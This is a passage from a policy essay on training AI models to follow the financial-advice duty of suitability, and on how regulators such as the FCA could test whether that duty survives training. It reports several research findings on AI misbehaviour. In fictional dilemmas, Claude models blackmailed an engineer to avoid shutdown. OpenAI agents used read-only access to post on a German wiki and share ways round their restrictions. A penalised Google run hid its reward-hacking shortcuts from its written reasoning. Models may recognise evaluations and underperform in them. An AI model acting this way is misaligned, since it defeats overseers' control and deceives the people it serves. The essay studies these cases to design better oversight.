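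OpenAI, Scale AI and Alibaba each chose their own experts. A profession might have chosen different people, and a group representing clients almost certainly would have. HealthBench's agreement with medical guidelines suggests that much of the experts' work is good. But experts hired by a developer or its supplier to write criteria have no duty to the client who will read the model's answer.

### Does training on rubrics work?

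It does, at least in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The table compares the rewards they used.

| How the training scored or chose answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of experts' answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| A single overall rating from a grader | 23.9% |
| A rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
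| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics gave the best results, and a model could write them about as well as physicians if it had a good answer to work from. A regulator might therefore do better to commission good answers from pension advisers than to ask them to write every criterion. The evidence is limited to a small model from 2024, and the training and test questions came from the same collection.

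A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer contained correct information, did worse than criteria written for each question. "Recommend only what suits this client" is also a general criterion, so someone has to convert it into specific requirements for each of thousands of clients. *ClinAlign* (2026) tried this in medicine by having a model turn written health principles into 7 to 20 checkable items per question. It also used other rubrics that physicians had revised. A financial regulator could supply the principles and check a sample of the items the model writes.

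Vanguard's experiment suggests that writing a training objective may take little expert time. Subject experts graded about 100 examples and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. They checked the results against the experts' grades before using them in training. The task was rewriting search queries, where a bad result is only a nuisance, so 100 examples would be far too few for pension advice. Even so, a regulator or a large adviser could afford to write a training objective. A firm that sells funds could too, and it might define "suitable" to include most of its own funds.

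### Learning the text itself

Writing a rubric for every question is unnecessary if the model can learn the definition and apply it. OpenAI introduced a method for this, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Its safety categories already included regulated advice. The method has four steps:

1. The developer puts the relevant part of the specification in the prompt and has a model reason about it before answering.
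2. A second model, which also has the text, grades the results, and the developer discards the poor ones.
3. The developer removes the specification from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the text unaided.
4. In reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the text scores the model's new answers.

A model trained this way on the suitability sentence might recall it when the man asks about his pension, notice that he hasn't said when he will retire, and ask him. It could do the same for a client whose circumstances nobody thought to include in a rubric.

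The grader is the weak point because it has only the same short sentence to work from as the model being trained. If both models interpret "suits this client" as "is popular with people of his age", the score will rise during training and nothing will correct the mistake. Kolt and colleagues complain that developers often illustrate broad principles with only a few brief scenarios. A regulator could easily supply more for suitability, starting with the facts about a client that the FCA and FINRA already require advisers to consider.

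### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether explanations help. Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it still behaved badly.

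| Training examples | Amount | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour and reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas like the test, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training examples that showed the model what to do helped only slightly, and it improved much more when the examples explained why. The advice examples achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though they were much less like the test. The model trained on them also did best in a separate audit of its general behaviour, where training on cases like the test brought no real improvement.

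In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The model also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chat transcripts with the same information, and the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

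For suitability, the equivalent would be documents that explain why advisers ask about retirement and savings, followed by worked cases in which an adviser gives those reasons. A model that had learned the reason (a client who needs the money soon cannot wait for prices to recover) might apply it to a house deposit or a divorce settlement without training on either, though this has not been shown. Almost everyone knows that blackmail is wrong, so the researchers needed only to make the model act on that knowledge, but an adviser's reasons often do not settle what suits a particular client. Kutasov and colleagues also worked with older models and acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

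Claude, not an outside professional, drafted these examples and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. A model that gets suitability wrong would rewrite answers about pensions badly, so financial planners should do the rewriting or at least check it. This is feasible for three million tokens, which are roughly 2.25 million words and would take about 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The larger set of 85 million tokens would take more than 4,000 hours.

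### Training on the law itself

The law already contains text, cases and reasons that developers could use to train models. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) was an early argument for using law to align AI with people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. Kolt and colleagues divide the field into three approaches: training models to comply with legal rules, teaching them how lawyers interpret unclear rules, and borrowing legal structures such as the fiduciary duty of loyalty.

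The main argument for using law to train models is its legitimacy. Legislators and courts make law in public and have to give reasons, while companies write most of the texts that models learn from. Law is also more detailed than any behaviour specification, because people have fought over its meaning in real disputes, and it sets different duties for different roles. The Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, publishes its decisions on complaints about unsuitable advice, with reasons. These decisions would make good worked cases, and they come from a body that does not sell AI models or funds. But they would need some balancing, because people rarely complain about advice that made them money. A model trained only on complaints might learn that advice is unsuitable when the market falls.

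One objection is that there may be no law for a model to follow. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that the law places duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons, so they currently have no legal duties to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this with how Spanish law treats certain entities that lack legal personality, but also examines whether the idea is technically feasible. Kolt and colleagues suggest training the model to act as the law would require of a human in its place, which needs no new law.

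That works well for fraud or theft, which are illegal for everybody, but less well for professional duties, which depend on who the human is. If the chatbot behaves like an authorised adviser, it must make sure its advice suits the man. If it behaves like an unauthorised person who answers such questions as a business, it must not make a personal recommendation, because that would be an offence in the UK. Training on the same legal texts could therefore produce a careful adviser or a model that refuses, depending on the role the developer picks. A developer that follows the FCA's reading of its own remit could leave the chatbot's behaviour unchanged.

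The model also has to identify which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues say this could depend on where the user, the developer, the deployer or the servers are. A saver in the UK might use an American company's chatbot on a server in Ireland. For suitability, the saver's location seems the obvious choice, because UK rules exist to protect UK clients and he would expect that protection. But he may never mention where he lives, and the word "pension" in his question is not enough to identify the country.

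A reader's comment on the blog post *Law-Following AI 1* argues that a model that follows human preferences will already comply with any law that is obviously a good idea, so developers might do better to encode what people want directly. The author replies that the proposal covers only a defined set of laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obey the law than among agents that ignore it. The objection is weak for professional advice, because savers often prefer things that don't suit them.

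Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a lower bound, to which developers can add other aims. They also see an advantage in having a target that updates whenever a legislature or court changes the law, but developers still have to update the model. If FINRA added a tenth client fact to its list, a developer would have to revise the rubrics, documents and cases, train the model again, and test whether it asked about the new fact.

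## How could an outside body check that a definition survived training?

An outside body could test the finished model on client cases that were not in its training and have professionals judge the answers. The developer's own scores are weaker evidence, because they usually come from a grader that may have applied the definition wrongly. The model can also stop matching the definition later, if it learns to score well with the grader instead of following the definition, handles a conversation unlike its training examples, or stays in use after the law has changed.

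### How five graders read the same rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI graders disagree when applying the same rules. The study adapted 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution and had five open-weight models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in more than 85%.

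They calculated the disagreement over each answer as its entropy:

disagreement = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of graders that gave each verdict. The result is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, this measure makes no allowance for chance, so five graders that passed every answer would get a perfect 0.

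One of the five most disputed rules requires the model to minimise assumptions about the user that the conversation does not support. The pension chatbot made roughly this mistake when it assumed, without saying so, that the man could wait for prices to recover. A grader that applied the rule only to stated assumptions might pass the chatbot's answer, but one that also applied it to unstated assumptions would fail it.

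He and colleagues tested two remedies, both borrowed from law. The simpler one is to tell the graders how to interpret a rule, for example by keeping to its literal words or by following its purpose. They tried 12 such instructions on the five most disputed rules. Graders without an instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on the rule about assumptions, but only a few reduced it on a rule about wanting solely to benefit humanity.

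The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged answers under each wording 12 times, following a different instruction each time. The table paraphrases three of the five rules that He and colleagues rewrote and gives the average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original rule | Disagreement | Revised rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
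| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe those rights | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |

The last two rules probably became easier to apply partly because they became weaker. An answer that says nothing about torture complies with the revised rule but might not comply with the original. A developer could similarly rewrite "recommend only what suits this client" as "do not recommend a product the client has rejected". Graders would almost always agree on whether an answer complied, and the pension answer would pass.

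Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may still differ from what the rulemaker intended. The regulator that wrote the suitability rule should therefore approve any rewording before a developer trains on it. The five graders were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, so today's models may disagree less.

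### Pleasing the grader and hiding the conduct

Even if every grader reads a rule correctly, a model can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes AI agents from OpenAI that were supposed to read the internet during a task but not write on it. They used their read access to leave 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they asked each other for answers and shared ways round their restrictions. A model that earns points for asking about retirement could do something similar on a small scale by recommending the fund first and asking the question in its last line.

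Penalties can make such conduct harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a developer some idea of why they acted as they did. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

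| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The penalised run was not part of any production model, and its tasks did not involve clients.

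Suppose a wealth manager's tool writes that a client is too close to retirement for a share fund but that recommending it will score well. If training penalises that sentence, the tool may stop writing it and still recommend the fund. A compliance officer who reads the file would then find nothing wrong.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative for other reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside body should therefore rely mainly on what a model recommends, and on whether the recommendation changes when a fact about the client changes.

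### Training that holds only in familiar cases

Lindsey, who writes for the Anthropic team that studies models' internals, says alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained on pension questions might ask about retirement when someone mentions a pension, but not when someone getting divorced asks what to do with a £180,000 settlement.

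Some training carries over to unfamiliar situations, as it did in the blackmail experiments. But nobody can tell from the training method whether a particular duty has carried over to a particular kind of client, so the tests have to include unfamiliar situations.

A fixed list of test questions will miss many failures. Anthropic has proposed abstractive red-teaming, a method that searches for categories of ordinary questions in which a model often breaks a stated principle. For suitability in financial advice, the search might find that a model fails to ask about savings when the user writes in a hurry, or when the money comes from an inheritance. Financial planners could then write test cases for each category. This seems more useful to a regulator than searching for one strange prompt that makes the model fail, because real clients are unlikely to write it.

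### Laws that differ and change

A model can also apply a rule that is correct only for another place or time. From 6 April 2027, most unused pension money is due to count towards a person's estate for UK inheritance tax. Before this change, advisers often told wealthy clients to spend their other savings first and leave the pension to their children. A model that learned this from older documents could keep giving that advice, and a grader with the same documents would approve. The advice could be right for a British saver in March 2027 but wrong by May. It could be wrong for an American at either date, because US retirement accounts already count towards the owner's estate.

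A regulator could publish a separate version of its definition for each country, each with an effective date. A firm could state that it had tested its tool on, for example, the UK pension cases for April 2027. Someone judging a complaint about older advice would use the version in force when the advice was given. Most test cases should stay the same between versions, or nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better model or from easier cases.

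### Decided cases and incident reports

Courts interpret unclear laws using earlier rulings and records of how those laws were made. He et al. point out that developers who train models on written principles have no real equivalent. A regulator could provide one by publishing its definitions with decided cases and the reasons for each verdict. The most useful cases would be borderline ones. For example, the same fund might get opposite verdicts for two clients who differ only in that one has a second pension.

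The FCA may already have usable material. Its review of the British Steel transfers found nearly half of the advice unsuitable, so the files should also contain plenty of acceptable advice, which would make them a more balanced source than complaints to the ombudsman. The FCA would first have to remove personal details, then get planners to rewrite the cases as conversations, because the files record meetings with human advisers.

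New test cases should come from incidents, and US aviation has a good model for collecting them. Since 1976, pilots and others have reported safety problems to NASA rather than to the regulator that could penalise them, and NASA removes their names. A wealth manager could likewise report that its tool had stopped asking about retirement after an update. The body receiving the report could add a case to the test, check whether other models had the same fault, and revise the definition if its wording had allowed the fault.

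Developers see far more incidents than anyone else, but they have a commercial reason not to disclose them. Outside researchers discovered the posts on the German wiki. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases, according to Clark. A regulator would need to define what counts as an incident of unsuitable advice, because a developer might otherwise report only those that others had already found.

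### Why the test must stay out of the training data

Developers should train on some of the decided cases but never on the ones in the test. A "held-out" test uses cases that neither the model nor the people training it have seen. It is meant to estimate how the model will treat new clients, which it can't do if the model has memorised the answers.

Suppose a model gives acceptable advice to 70% of new clients. A regulator tests it on 500 cases, but 400 of them were in the training data and the model has learned to answer all of those correctly. Its score will be

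(400 × 100% + 100 × 70%) ÷ 500 = 94%.

The model still fails three new clients in ten.

A test can lose its value even if none of its cases enter the training data. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model that would each give acceptable advice to 80% of clients. On 400 test cases, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score nearly 84% on average. If the developer sees every score and releases the top-scoring version, it will appear to have improved the model, even though that version is no better than the others. The regulator should therefore limit how often a developer can take the test and use new cases for the final check.

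Keeping every case secret would be unfair to developers, who need to know what a good answer contains. Like MLCommons, the regulator could release practice cases with the definition and keep only the test cases secret. After each round, it could publish the old test so that advisers and developers could dispute the verdicts, and replace it with a new one. Professional exams work in much the same way.

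If a model scores 95% on the practice cases and 75% on equally difficult secret cases, its training has probably not carried over to new cases. The regulator can find out roughly where the definition's meaning was lost by also giving the answers to the secret cases to the developer's grader.

| Does the grader agree with the planners? | Practice cases | Secret cases | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
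| No | Any score | Any score | The wording, or how the grader reads it |
| Yes | Poor | Poor | Training was too weak |
| Yes | Good | Poor | Training holds only in familiar cases |
| Yes | Good | Good | None found, so check real conversations |

This comparison matters because the remedy depends on the cause of the failure. Retraining the model won't help if its grader applies the definition incorrectly. If the model follows the definition only in conversations about pensions, rewriting the definition won't fix the problem.

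### What the FCA does and what Mills recommends

The FCA's closest existing scheme is AI Live Testing, which it set up in 2025 for firms nearly ready to use an AI tool in the market. Its first participants included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. FCA staff and a specialist testing company, Advai, discuss with each firm how to test and monitor its tool. The FCA also has a Supercharged Sandbox for experiments at an earlier stage, where firms can use computing power and data they might not have themselves.

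The FCA drew on both schemes for its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice. The examples can help another firm design a test, but they are not a set of client cases with verdicts, so two firms could follow them and still disagree about whether the pension answer was suitable.

In his fourth recommendation, Mills goes further and proposes that the FCA's AI Lab build a permanent capability to assess the models and systems that financial firms use. The Lab would work with developers as well as firms, and start earlier in a model's development. Mills argues that the FCA may need its own understanding of how models behave instead of relying solely on assessments by firms and providers. The Lab would publish what it learned "without becoming a certification function".

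The Lab would be the natural place for a suitability test. Mills wants it to produce usable outputs without building large-scale infrastructure, and a few thousand client cases would fit. But he also wants it to concentrate on new architectures and more capable models. The pension chatbot made its mistake with an existing architecture, and millions of people can already use models that might repeat it. Testing current models on ordinary questions would probably help savers more in the next few years than developing new ones.

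Mills leaves the decision to the FCA's board and executive. In October the FCA said it was incorporating six of his seven recommendations into its current work, which is encouraging but does not commit it to testing any particular chatbot. AI Live Testing and the sandbox are designed for firms with a product to try. A general-purpose model would normally be tested only as part of such a product, with the firm's own instructions and guardrails, so the version that answered the man with the pension would remain untested.

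### Tests in Singapore, the United States and medicine

Singapore has gone further in matching firms with outside testers. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The participants found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular use, and that using language models as graders required care and human checks. Both findings support having planners write the test cases for pension advice. But the pilot was voluntary and each pair chose its own tests, so the results do not show whether one bank's tool is safer than another's.

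In the US, the best precedent comes from face recognition. For years, companies have sent their software to NIST, the national standards agency, which runs it on its own computers using photographs the companies have not seen. NIST then publishes the results, naming the company behind each one. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched the faces of some ethnic groups 10 to 100 times more often than those of others. Because all the companies had taken the same test, they could hardly blame the findings on a badly chosen one.

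A pension test could copy the secrecy and the public results, but its verdicts would be less certain because planners can disagree about a fund, whereas two photographs either show the same person or do not. The test body should report unanimous cases separately from those where the planners disagreed.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, comes closer to what Mills has in mind because it works directly with developers. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to examine their models before and after release. These agreements show that leading developers will accept outside tests without a law requiring them, but the tests mainly concern national security. Google's safety report similarly describes independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

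Medicine has examples of both secret data and joint testing. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a government-funded US archive, withholds some of its scans so that independent testers can use images that developers have never seen. The UK medicines regulator works with companies and hospitals through its AI Airlock scheme on problems such as false statements in AI-generated reports and changes in performance after release. Like AI Live Testing, the Airlock is more useful for working out how to regulate a product than for ranking products.

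### Skills and access

A regulator needs people who understand both models and clients, and Mills says that AI will require significant new skills in the FCA's workforce. Getting those skills would be harder than writing the cases. If one planner needs an hour to write a case and another needs half an hour to check it, 1,000 cases would take 1,500 hours, or about one person's working year. A regulator that spends around £800 million a year can afford that.

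Engineers who can run the tests and notice when a model is exploiting them are much harder to hire, because AI developers can pay more. The FCA could borrow some of these engineers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. There would be little benefit in the FCA building its own laboratory or the institute writing its own definition of suitability.

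Access is a bigger obstacle. Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, so the FCA could begin without special powers. But every question passes through the developer's servers, so after one round the developer could have the whole test. NIST avoids this by running the software itself, but the developer of a leading closed model is unlikely to hand over its weights. A more realistic arrangement is a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, and lets an auditor check its logs. The regulator could also change the ages, sums and wording of its cases between rounds.

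Some questions can be answered only by inspecting a model's internal activity. Lindsey's team is working on methods that do this to find reasoning the model does not write down. These might one day show whether a tool had identified a fund as unsuitable before recommending it, but an outside body would need much deeper access to the model to use them. Without new powers, the FCA would need each developer's consent, and the developers with the worst results would have the most reason to refuse.

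### Tuning to the test and seeming to approve

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary driving.

A model can behave differently when tested, even if nobody intends it to. Google's report includes a section on whether models recognise evaluations and deliberately underperform in them. Most savers wouldn't list their age, income and savings in neat order, as a test conversation might, so a model may learn to be careful only when a client's message is neatly written. The regulator should base its cases on real conversations, with users' consent, and compare the results with a sample of answers that firms gave to actual clients. For a general-purpose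 chatbot, the regulator would need the developer's help to get such a sample.

A published test can also mislead the public. If the FCA examined a chatbot, its developer could advertise the test, and many savers already believe that AI financial information is regulated. Mills's warning against certification addresses this, but a regulator can seem to approve a product without issuing a certificate. Regulators may be under strong pressure to reassure people, since Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that the review came after MPs criticised them.

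Publishing nothing would avoid this misunderstanding, but savers and small advice firms would learn nothing from the test. The FCA could instead publish the number of failures without a grade or pass mark. For example, it could report that one version of a chatbot, tested on a given date, recommended a fund without asking about retirement in 14 of 400 cases. That is a rate of 3.5%, though the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 6%. The notice should also say that the result covers only pension questions from UK savers and lapses when the developer updates the model.
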